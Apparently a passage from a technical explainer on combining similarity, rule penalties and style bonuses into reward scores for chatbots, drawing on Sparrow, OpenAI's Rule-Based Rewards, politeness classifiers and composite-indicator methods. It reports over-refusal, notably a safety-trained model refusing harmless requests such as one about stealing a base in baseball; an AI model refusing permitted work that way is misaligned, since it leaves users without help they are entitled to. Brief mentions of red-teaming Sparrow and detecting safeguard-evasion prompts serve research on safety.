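Newer detectors, often called guard models, cover more kinds of harm and more languages. Among those described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), WildGuard also detects refusals and prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, PolyGuard works in many languages, and Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, so a designer could give controversial texts half the penalty. Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from rules in plain language, so a new rule no longer requires thousands of human labels. But every guard model still has to trade missed violations against false alarms, and *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a model that relies on keywords will block many harmless users.

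Automatic checks for broken rules now often agree closely with people, at least on clear cases. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested a way to edit a trained model so that it stops giving unsafe replies, and had two annotators check the study's safety classifier. In English, the classifier counted 84 unsafe replies before the edit and the annotators counted 88. After the edit, the classifier counted 7 and the annotators 3. The classifier and the annotators agreed on 96% of the replies both times. The Chinese results were similar, with the classifier counting 86 to the annotators' 90 before the edit and 5 to their 3 after it. In both languages the classifier flagged too few replies before the edit and too many after it, as expected when violations become rare, although counts as small as 7 and 3 could differ by chance.

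*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research reporting that harmful-content detectors still disproportionately flag text resembling African-American English, even when it never mentions race. Reward models, which score replies during training, are on average about 4% less accurate on such text.

A good safety detector can also miss most violations of a rule it was not built to check. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma-27B, a guard model from Google, on prompts asking for misinformation. The model marked 6% of the English prompts as unsafe, 3% of the Urdu prompts and none of the Igbo prompts. A shop that used such a model would have little protection against a chatbot that invents a returns policy.

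### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions, was an early system to use penalties based on written rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) explains how its developers divided good behaviour into 23 plain-language rules and asked people about each one separately. Some participants tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a single model that takes a conversation and the text of a rule and gives the probability that the reply breaks it, again by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

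Sparrow combined these probabilities in two ways with a preference score, which predicts how much people will like a reply. To choose among candidate replies, it multiplied the preference score by the rule scores, so a near-certain breach worked much like a veto. For reinforcement learning, it added the normalised preference score to the average of the rule scores. Averaging weakens the penalty for a single breach, because with 23 rules, one certain violation lowers an otherwise perfect average by only 1/23, or about 0.04.

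People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The training did not improve compliance with every rule, and the method needed more than 14,000 human-labelled conversations.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of those human labels with answers from an LLM judge. The work, done at OpenAI, covered how a chatbot should respond to requests involving erotic content, hate speech, crime and self-harm. Its policy assigns each request one of three kinds of response. A request for malware should get a short apology and a plain refusal. Someone who asks about ways to harm themselves should get an empathetic reply that declines to give methods. An acceptable request should get an answer.

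The method is built from 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "contains disallowed content". Mu and colleagues observed that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy. The researchers tuned the judge model's prompts by hand on 518 replies they labelled themselves.

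Rules then rank the combinations of propositions. When the chatbot should refuse, the best reply is a brief apology with a plain refusal. The same refusal with a minor style flaw is acceptable, a refusal that lectures the user is worse, and a reply with the forbidden content is worst. When the chatbot should answer, refusing counts against it. The same proposition can therefore earn or lose points depending on the request, so the chatbot can't avoid all penalties by refusing everything.

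The program also computes how likely a reply is to belong to each of these classes by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. For example, if the ideal class required only an apology, a refusal and no lecturing, and the judge gave these probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, the product would be 0.684. The program then rescales the five class probabilities so that they add up to 1. Together, the propositions and classes give between 18 and 23 numbers per reply, depending on the kind of response required.

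The total reward is

R(x, y) = H(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here H is the score from a reward model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness, φᵢ is one of the numbers just described, and wᵢ is its weight. H corresponds to similarity in the headphones formula.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserves a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. Because the researchers had ordered each reply to specification, they knew the correct ranking without asking anyone. A fitting procedure then looked for the weights that minimise the average, over all pairs of a better and a worse reply, of

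max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The hinge loss is zero when the better reply leads by at least 1 point. If it leads by only 0.2 points, the loss is 0.8.

The weights are fitted using the total reward, so each penalty becomes large enough to overturn the helpfulness score where necessary. In an invented case, H scores instructions for building a bomb at 3.0 and a polite refusal at 1.0, and the judge puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.95 for the instructions and 0.02 for the refusal. If no other feature separated the two replies, the weight on this probability would have to be about −3.2 or lower for the refusal to lead by 1 point. A weight of −0.3, the size of the penalty weight in the headphones example, would leave the instructions far ahead. Because there are so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response are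 enough.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from judgements of helpfulness, another also learned from human ratings of safety, and the third also learned from the rules. Researchers on the team checked replies without knowing which version had produced them. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, separately checked replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

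| Training | Free of unsafe content (people) | Free of needless refusals (people) | Safe (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The model trained on human safety ratings was the safest, but it refused many harmless requests, including one about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with rules was somewhat less safe but avoided most of the needless refusals. Combining the first two columns into an F1 score gives 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for human safety ratings and 95.8 for helpfulness alone. This score treats a harmful reply and a needless refusal as equally bad, so anyone who considers harmful replies much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings. The rules' lead of 1.3 points over helpfulness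 alone could also be chance, though Llama Guard's figures show a clear gain in safety.

The comparison may have been unfair to the human ratings. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of refusals that annotators had rated poorly. The researchers added such examples, but the ratings may still fall short of the best that human raters could have provided. The episode does show an advantage of explicit rules, since a designer can correct a rule directly without having to find out what is missing from thousands of ratings.

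The method depends on a capable judge. The largest model judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on average and the next largest 74.8%. Weaker judges left safety about the same but led to more needless refusals. Accuracy also varied with the question. The largest model was right 99.2% of the time about insulting language, but only 82.9% of the time about whether a reply was complete and accurate.

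The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal reply, −1 for disallowed content and values in between for the other classes. Hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than fitted weights did. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made the model about as safe as the one trained on human ratings, with fewer needless refusals.

### Choosing rules for each conversation

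Mu and colleagues could apply every proposition that belonged to a given kind of response because there were only about twenty. With a longer list, many rules have nothing to do with a given conversation. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with 100 safety rules and uses five for each pair of replies. An LLM judge scores both replies on all 100 rules, and the method picks the rules on which the two scores differ most, with a bonus for rules whose embeddings are close to that of the user's message. A smaller model learns to predict this choice, so later pairs need to be judged on only five rules.

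The average score on the five rules determines which reply is better, and a reward model is trained on these decisions. This model scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the right reply. It scored 93.9 when trained with all 100 rules, 93.3 with five random rules for each pair and 92.9 with five fixed rules. The gain came mostly from questions that a chatbot should refuse. On harmless questions that contain alarming words, the adaptive version scored 93.2 and the version with all the rules scored 95.6, so the adaptive version favours refusals more.

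Choosing the largest differences is risky because the judge makes mistakes. Among 100 noisy comparisons, some of the widest gaps will be errors, and the method tends to select them. The method also needs two replies to compare, so a composite score that rates one reply at a time can select rules only by their relevance to the conversation.

### A rule about the returns policy

In the headphones example, the penalty covers only insults, so reply B loses almost nothing for its false promise. The shop could add the rule "The reply must not misstate the returns policy", which an LLM judge can enforce if its prompt includes the policy, the customer's question and the reply. A word list would not work, because "you can return them" is correct if the headphones are faulty.

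Suppose the judge gives reply B a 0.90 probability of breaking the new rule, and the penalty is the highest probability on any rule. Reply B's penalty then rises from 0.05 to 0.90, and its score becomes 0.510 − 0.270 + 0.100 = 0.340. If the other replies' penalties do not change, the correct reply A now leads with 0.414, ahead of B and of the insulting reply C, which scores 0.260. If the penalty were instead the average of the probabilities on the two rules, reply B would have a penalty of 0.475 and a score of about 0.47, and this wrong answer would stay in first place.

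The new order depends on the judge being fairly sure, because reply B falls behind reply A only if reply B's penalty is above 0.65. If the judge misreads the blunt reply A and gives it a penalty of more than 0.27, reply B ranks above reply A again. Accuracy questions were among the hardest for OpenAI's judge, so the shop should expect more errors on this rule than on the one against insults. It can measure these errors by labelling a few hundred replies itself, including plenty of correct answers as curt as reply A.

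## Adding credit for politeness and other style

In the headphones example, the warm reply B gets the full style bonus of 0.10 and the blunt reply A gets none. A person can tell at a glance which is more polite, but a program has to measure something in the text. Small decisions about what to measure and how can change which reply gets the bonus.

### Counting polite phrases

The simplest method is to search the reply for phrases on a list. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) published three such lists in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. The politeness list has eight entries, including "please", "thanks", "no worries" and "I'm sorry". The second list contains supportive phrases, such as "you'll be fine" and "happy for you", and the third cheerful ones, such as "glad" and "happy".

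The researchers trained their chatbots to draw positive reactions from users and did not reward them for using these phrases. After noticing that the chatbots' language had become more polite, supportive and cheerful, they wrote the lists to measure the change. A crude list may be good enough for comparing averages, but in a composite score every match adds points to an individual reply.

*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) includes a conversation that is a good test of the politeness list. A user tells a chatbot trained on film dialogue that they feel sad. The chatbot answers "no" and, when the user insists, "i'm sorry, i'm sorry. i don't want to know". The user calls it weird, and it answers "i'm sorry." The table applies the list to the chatbot's last two replies and to two invented ones that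 a sad user might prefer.

| Reply | Words | Matches | Capped at 1 | Matches per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i'm sorry, i'm sorry. i don't want to know" | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| "i'm sorry." | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Invented: "I'm sorry to hear that. Would you like to tell me what happened?" | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Invented: "That sounds hard. What happened?" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting every match ranks the dismissive reply first. With the style weight of 0.1, its two apologies would add 0.2 to its score, and ten would add 1.0, more than the 0.6 a reply can get for perfect similarity. A cap removes the credit for repetition, but the dismissive reply still gets as much as the sympathetic one. Dividing by length keeps long replies from getting extra credit just for being long, but here it gives the bare apology the highest politeness score and the dismissive reply almost three times the score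 of the sympathetic one. The reply that asks what happened gets nothing under any of these methods.

Keyword matching can also go wrong. Case-sensitive matching would miss the chatbot's lower-case apologies, while a plain text search finds "please" inside "displeased" and "happy" inside "unhappy". Matching whole words prevents the second problem, but it still gives credit for "not happy". The misjudged reply "i'm just so happy for you" from the 2016 Twitter test matches both the supportive and cheerful lists.

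### Politeness strategies and the Stanford classifier

A phrase list gives each entry the same credit wherever it appears. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) measured how polite readers find such phrases. They collected requests between editors on Wikipedia and between users on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each of almost 11,000 requests on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". This collection is now known as the Stanford Politeness Corpus.

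The researchers put all raters' scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. They then searched the Wikipedia requests for 20 politeness strategies, taken largely from linguistic theory. The table lists some of them. If a strategy had no effect on politeness, 25% of the requests that use it would fall in the politest quarter.

| Strategy | Example | Average politeness | In the politest quarter |
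|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking | "I really appreciate that…" | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more…" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you…" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apologising | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you…" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" as the first word | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Blunt opening | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

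"Please" sounds polite in the middle of a sentence but slightly rude at the start, where it usually introduces a command. The figure for apologies also comes from requests, where writers say "sorry to bother you" to acknowledge the trouble they are causing, so it is weak evidence of how polite a chatbot sounds when it apologises for not wanting to listen.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used the strategies, together with individual words, to train a classifier that separates the politest quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. On Wikipedia, it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a fresh group of human raters. When they trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 80.9% for people and 50% for guessing. A shop's chatbot mostly answers requests instead of making them, so its messages probably differ from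 Wikipedia requests more than Stack Exchange requests do.

The test also left out the middle half of the requests, where raters rarely all agreed. All five raters agreed on whether a Wikipedia request was polite or impolite for 51% of requests in the politest quarter and 62% in the least polite, but for only 3% and 8% in the two quarters between. Many ordinary chatbot replies probably fall in that middle range, so a style bonus should not depend on the difference between a politeness score of 0.45 and one of 0.55.

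The classifier can still do better than a phrase list. Wang, Papangelis and colleagues (2020), in *Can You be More Social?*, ran it on text messages from a ride-hailing company's staff to new drivers. A message beginning "Please download the Partner app" scored 0.27, and a friendly greeting asking whether the driver was still interested scored 0.43. A longer message with a greeting, good news and a request beginning "Could you please" scored 0.97. The list from Jaques and colleagues would give full credit to the first and third messages and none to the second.

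Word lists can work well if a classifier learns from human ratings how much each group of words should count. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) trained classifiers on the Stanford corpus with PoliteLex, a set of politeness word lists. They were only slightly less accurate than classifiers using the original study's features. Combining PoliteLex with two general word lists gave the best results.

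### Other languages and cultures

Each new language needs its own word lists, and often nobody is available to write them. *TyDiP* (2022) therefore generated lists for nine languages automatically from the English ones. This worked for 15 of the 20 strategies, while the other five require a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Lists translated from English also miss distinctions that English doesn't make, such as the choice between "tu" and "vous" in French.

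The original figures are worth checking, even for English. *TyDiP* reports that the Stanford study found sentences beginning with "I" less polite, but the study gives them an average of +0.12. Sentences beginning with "you", as in "You've reverted yourself", were the less polite ones, scoring −0.30.

The Stanford study and *HelpSteer* (2023), a collection of chatbot replies rated for helpfulness and other qualities, both used only raters who lived in the United States. *HelpSteer*'s makers say they are not certain that its ratings reflect opinion in other countries. A style bonus based on such data rewards what US raters consider polite or helpful, which may not suit a shop with customers in Osaka.

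### Sentiment and questions

Many designers score emotional tone instead of politeness. VADER, a rule-based sentiment program, splits a text into positive, negative and neutral shares that add up to 1. It scored one of the ride-hailing messages as 49% positive; the message wishes the driver luck and calls two links "your best friends". Because this score is a share of the whole text, adding an equally long neutral explanation of what to do with the links would roughly halve it, although the message would be no less friendly and probably more useful.

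Jaques and colleagues scored positive tone with a model that predicts which of 64 emojis fit a text. They gave each emoji a weight, high for happy ones and low for angry or sad ones, and added up the weighted predictions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also measured emotional match, using the cosine similarity between the model's emoji predictions for the user's message and those for the reply. Neither score measures kindness directly, and the two can disagree. A cheerful reply to a sad user scores well on positive tone but poorly on emotional match.

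Some designers also give credit for questions, because asking questions is a sign of attention. Jaques and colleagues give a reply 0.5 for containing a question word, such as "how" or "why", and another 0.5 for a question mark. "Can I help?" therefore scores 0.5, as does "I know how". The maximum is 1, so a reply can't keep raising its score by asking more questions. Even so, some of the chatbots trained on a reward that included this measure ended up asking a question in every reply.

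In the ride-hailing study, drivers who received a more polite message were more likely to reply within 24 hours and to complete their first trip within a week. Drivers who received a more positive message were also more likely to complete a first trip, but less likely to reply. The researchers suspected this was because staff sent congratulations after each completed step, which are very positive and need no reply. These findings are correlations from messages between people. The analysis accounted for message length and the driver's history, but staff may still have written more warmly to drivers who were doing well.

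### Length, formatting and human preference

People often prefer longer replies, but how strongly depends on the replies and on how researchers ask for ratings. The correlation between a reply's length and its rated helpfulness was 0.20 in *HelpSteer* but only 0.08 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Raters also scored verbosity, meaning how wordy a reply is for the question asked, and its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Correctness, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in *HelpSteer2*.

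The researchers conclude that their raters paid less attention to wordiness. The replies had also grown from an average of 497 characters to 1,493, and extra detail probably improves a terse answer more than a full one. The rating instructions may also matter. One of their examples is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3.

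Formatting is easy to count, since chatbots mark headings, bold text and lists with special characters. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, uses such counts to separate style from substance. Its ranking gives each chatbot a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely one chatbot is to beat the other. With style control, the formula has an extra term:

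log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ · (style of A − style of B)

Style here means the reply's length and its number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each of these features has its own γ. Fitting the formula to all the votes shows how much each feature affects a reply's chance of winning. The strengths then estimate how the chatbots would compare if their replies were equally long and similarly formatted.

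Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against chatbot B, which is log-odds of 0.41. If A's replies are longer and the length term accounts for 0.30 of that, 0.11 remains, and A would win about 53% of votes at equal length. In this invented example, adjusting for length removes most of A's lead. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, also corrects for length because the judge tends to favour longer answers.

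### Rewarding style or removing it

A designer must therefore decide whether style should count. If the score is meant to predict people's satisfaction, leaving out style that they respond to makes the prediction worse. Sometimes style is also part of what makes a reply right. For example, OpenAI's rules for replies about self-harm require empathy. Theories of politeness give some support for counting style. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes models in which a speaker trades accuracy off against a social goal, and a weighted sum of similarity and style has much the same form. However, those models mostly explain choices between a few fixed phrasings, not open-ended replies like a chatbot's.

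The case for removing style is strongest when the score is meant to show which system gives better answers. A chatbot can thank the customer without having any information about the returns policy. In the headphones example, moving the thanks from reply B to reply A would lower B's score to 0.495 and raise A's to 0.514, if nothing else changed. The correct reply, A, would then rank first because of the thanks, even though neither reply's answer to the customer's question had changed.

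Statistical removal also has a drawback. When a reply is long because it includes a step that the others leave out, style control can't fully separate the value of that step from the value of length. A list may likewise help the reader by making instructions easier to follow. Style control works best when the votes include many long replies that are poor and short ones that are good.

To compare systems without counting style, it is better to include the style term when fitting the composite score's weights and then give every reply the same style value. If a designer leaves politeness out of the fit, and polite replies also tend to resemble the reference, similarity will get some of the credit for politeness. For a customer-service chatbot, I expect most shops to want scores both with and without style differences, but they should not take a higher score that comes from politeness as evidence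 of greater accuracy.

### Negative weights for style

A designer can also subtract points for a style feature. The reward models built on HelpSteer2 predict five ratings from 0 to 4 for each reply. To test the models on RewardBench, the researchers searched for the best weights to combine these ratings.

| Model size (parameters) | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
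|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340 billion | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

The paper prints the larger model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", evidently a typo for 0.3. With the smaller model, a reply loses 0.80 points if its verbosity rises from 2 to 4, the same as if its correctness drops by one point. But complexity, which measures how advanced the language is, has a positive weight, and a reply that scores one point higher on both complexity and verbosity gains 0.15 points overall.

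The negative weight on verbosity is compatible with the raters finding wordier replies very slightly more helpful, because it applies when the other four ratings stay the same. The predicted helpfulness and complexity may already include some credit for length, which the negative weight would then partly offset. The weights also come from a search on the benchmark itself, so they may not suit other replies. When the researchers used the smaller model to train chatbots, they kept its weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped complexity and verbosity.

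Whether a style should earn a bonus or a penalty can depend on who is supposed to be speaking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a language model to write a particular human user's next message, which could help developers test and train chatbots. An LLM judge compares the model's message with the user's real one. Each message can earn up to 3 points, 1 each for responding to the right thing, having a plausible goal and matching the user's style. The judge also rates four faults from 0 to 1, including sounding like an assistant, and deducts three times their average.

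Signs of an assistant include bulleted action plans, generic reassurance, too many dashes and stock phrases such as "You're absolutely right". The judge should not deduct points for formatting that is natural on the platform or in the user's earlier messages. In a shop's chatbot, a numbered list of steps for returning headphones might well deserve a bonus.

The assistant-like fault alone can lower a message's score by at most 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points. If the two messages are otherwise equal, this lowers the judge's verdict from 4 ("cannot tell") to 3 on a seven-point scale and the reward from 0.50 to 0.33.

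A separate length penalty allows a range of lengths instead of always favouring shorter messages. In chat, a message loses nothing if it is between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one. At twice the length, the penalty is 0.2 × (2 − 1.4)/1.4, or about 0.09, and the maximum is 0.40. A shop could use a similar range to discourage rambling without rewarding one-word answers, but it would need to choose a suitable length for each kind of question.

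In chat comparisons, people trying to identify the real user's message chose the trained model's message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on similarity to the real message. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants judged whole messages, so these results do not show how much the penalty for assistant-like phrasing contributed.

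## Putting components on one scale and combining them

The five HelpSteer2 ratings all run from 0 to 4, so a designer can weight and add them without rescaling. But most composite scores mix components with different ranges, such as similarities that mostly fall between 0.75 and 0.95 and a politeness bonus that is either 0 or 1. The designer must first put these on a common scale, then choose a rule for combining them, which doesn't have to be addition.

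People who rank countries and universities also have to put different measures on one scale and combine them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of national performance in areas such as innovation, treats these as separate steps and covers several methods for each.

### Min-max scaling and z-scores

Min-max scaling turns the lowest value of a component into 0 and the highest into 1:

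x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

If similarities run from 0.75 to 0.95, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 turns 0.85 into 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. A weight of 0.6 then lets similarity move the total by up to 0.6 instead of 0.12. But one garbled reply with a similarity of 0.15 would undo most of this. The range would grow to 0.80, the ordinary replies would all fall between 0.75 and 1, and similarity could shift their totals by only 0.15. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises designers to plot the values first and to consider treating outliers if the distribution is very lopsided. One treatment, winsorisation, replaces an outlier with the next highest or lowest value, which here is 0.75.

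A z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean.

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Z-scores give every component the same mean and spread, while min-max scaling only gives them the same end points. If similarity has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a similarity of 0.95 has a z-score of 2. But Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, warn that z-scores may work poorly for very lopsided components, and rule penalties are usually lopsided. If 2% of replies break a rule, a penalty of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a breach lowers the reply's score by 1/0.14, or about 7 units. If the chatbot improves and only 0.2% of replies break the rule, the same breach lowers the score by about 22 units.

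With both methods, a reply's score depends on the other replies in the batch. To compare this month's chatbot with last month's, the shop should calculate the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of replies, and reuse those values. It can leave penalties as they are, since 0 and 1 already have a clear meaning.

### Stated weights and actual influence

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. If similarity has a weight of 0.6 and style 0.1, a reply that loses 0.1 of similarity needs 0.6 more style to keep the same score. These weights alone don't show that similarity matters six times as much as style.

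A component's influence on the total also depends on how much the component varies. Suppose similarity has a weight of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while style has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A typical difference in style then moves the total by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, more than the 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for similarity, even though style has a sixth of the weight. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, of which similarity accounts for 36% and style for 64%. To give similarity six times the influence of style, the designer would have to make its weight 48 times as large, or convert both components to z-scores before applying the original weights.

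Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives each a weight of one third. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and only 0.02 for each of the others. Z-scores would fix this, but they don't correct for correlation between components. If all three vary equally but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlations are 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications, because the index partly counts the same thing twice. A rubric with separate criteria for greeting the customer, thanking her and sounding friendly has the same problem.

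Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the components' actual influence. In most cases, the components were so closely related that the designers could not have fixed this by choosing other weights unless some were negative.

Components don't always need equal influence. If 0.2% of replies break a rule that has a weight of 0.3, the weighted penalty's standard deviation is only about 0.013, less than half that of weighted similarity. For the few replies that break the rule, the penalty may still matter more than any other component. Variance is a good check on components that distinguish ordinary replies from one another, but a designer should judge a penalty by its effect on the replies that deserve it.

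### Sums, products and minimums

In the headphones example, the rule against misstating the returns policy put the correct reply A ahead of the wrong reply B, by 0.414 to 0.340. If reply B instead copies the reference almost word for word but changes "only if they are faulty" to "even if they are not faulty", its similarity could rise to 0.98. The judge still gives it a 0.90 probability of breaking the rule, but its score becomes 0.588 − 0.270 + 0.100 = 0.418, and it ranks above reply A again.

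This is compensation, in which a gain on one component makes up for a failure on another. Any weighted sum allows it. The table shows the three replies' scores under a sum and four alternatives, where x is similarity, p is the penalty and t is style. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Formula | A: correct, blunt | B: copied, wrong | C: correct, insulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6x − 0.3p + 0.1t | 0.414 | 0.418 | 0.260 |
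| Product | x(1 − p)t | 0 | 0.098 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | the lowest of x, 1 − p and t | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Hierarchy | 0.3(1 − p) + 0.6(1 − p)x + 0.1(1 − p)xt | 0.706 | 0.099 | 0.082 |
| Veto | −1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise the weighted sum | 0.414 | −1 | −1 |

Multiplying the components or taking their minimum keeps reply B's score low, but it also gives reply A a score of zero because it has no greeting. These rules suit components that every acceptable reply must have, and a reply can be acceptable without being polite. The hierarchy and the veto both rank reply A first.

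A vetoed reply should receive a fixed score lower than any a permitted reply can get. If that score were 0, a reply vetoed for a false promise could rank above a harmless but off-topic one whose total is slightly negative.

A designer can also keep the sum and make the penalty heavy enough to work much like a veto. Similarity and style together can add at most 0.7 points, so with a penalty weight of 0.78, a reply with a penalty of 0.90 could not score above zero.

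In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) compared four ways of combining two scores after min-max scaling. One score measured a reply's similarity to a reference reply, and the other was a neural network's estimate of how well the reply fit the user's message. They trained the network to score real replies higher than random ones, so nobody had to rate any training examples. Nine volunteers then used a 0 to 2 scale to rate replies to messages from the Chinese forum Douban. One system retrieved existing replies, and another, a neural network, wrote new ones. The table gives Pearson correlations with the volunteers' ratings, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

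| Measure | Retrieved replies | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference only | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Fit with the message only | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean (root of the product) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Average agreement between volunteers | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The maximum did worse than the neural network alone. It is too lenient, since a reply only has to do well on one component. The other three rules performed almost equally well, but the choice between them can still matter. A correlation mostly reflects typical replies, while the rules differ most on replies that are excellent in one respect and terrible in another, like the new reply B. Such replies may be rare in a sample of forum messages.

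### Components in order of importance

The hierarchy in the table comes from Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They argue that a reply first has to be understandable, then has to make sense in the conversation, and only then gets credit for being likable. Their score, USL-H, is

S = α₁U + α₂UM + α₃UML

Here U is understandability, M is how much sense the reply makes, L is likability, and the weights α add up to 1. If a reply makes no sense, M is 0 and likability adds nothing to the score. The designer can choose what likability means for the task, such as specific detail or empathy.

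To test the order, four volunteers marked 250 replies as understandable or not, sensible or not, and detailed or not, and rated each one overall from 0 to 3. Detail made almost no difference to the overall rating of a reply that did not make sense. Sensible replies that lacked detail got higher ratings than detailed replies that did not make sense. Averaging the three marks would have given these two groups about the same score.

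The automatic version gave less clear-cut results. Phy and colleagues trained one model to recognise scrambled sentences and another to tell a real reply from a random one, and measured detail by how poorly a language model predicted the words. Their hierarchy correlated at 0.68 with the overall ratings, against 0.63 for a plain average of the same three components. But the second model, which measured sensibleness, reached 0.69 on its own. With weights taken from the volunteers' marks, the hierarchy rose to 0.70 and the average fell to 0.53. I suspect the average fell because those weights came from yes-or-no marks, while the automatic components have different spreads and errors.

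These results are not for the formula as first written. In early tests, Phy and colleagues found it unstable, because a mistake about understandability cancelled everything else. They therefore dropped U from the second and third terms, on the assumption that an unintelligible reply would fail the test for sense anyway:

S = α₁U + α₂M + α₃ML

Suppose all weights are one third and a perfect reply gets 1 for sense and likability, but the understandability model wrongly gives it 0.1. The reply's combined score is 0.10 under the original formula and 0.70 under the simplified one. Simplifying the formula was sensible, since the understandability model's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with human marks.

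When Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbot in 2023, it used either a helpfulness score or a safety score for each reply, rather than their sum. Each score came from a separate reward model. Meta used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. High helpfulness therefore could not offset low safety in a detailed answer to a dangerous request. The drawback is that once a reply is above the threshold, making it safer does not raise its score unless the prompt is marked as risky.

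### Averaging over a conversation

The simplest way to score a whole conversation is to average the scores of its replies, but good replies can then offset a bad one. A conversation with nine replies at 0.9 and one at 0 averages 0.81, slightly more than one with ten replies at 0.8, even if the reply scored 0 gave the customer the wrong rule. Using the lowest reply score for the whole conversation, or a veto that any reply can trigger, prevents this.

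Turns can also have different weights. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, start from the idea that the first few turns do most to shape a user's impression. They had 17 chatbots talk to simulated users for up to ten turns, and a judge model scored every reply for qualities such as empathy. In a conversation of T turns, the first two have a weight of α each and the others share the rest equally:

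w₁ = w₂ = α, and wₜ = (1 − 2α)/(T − 2) for every later turn

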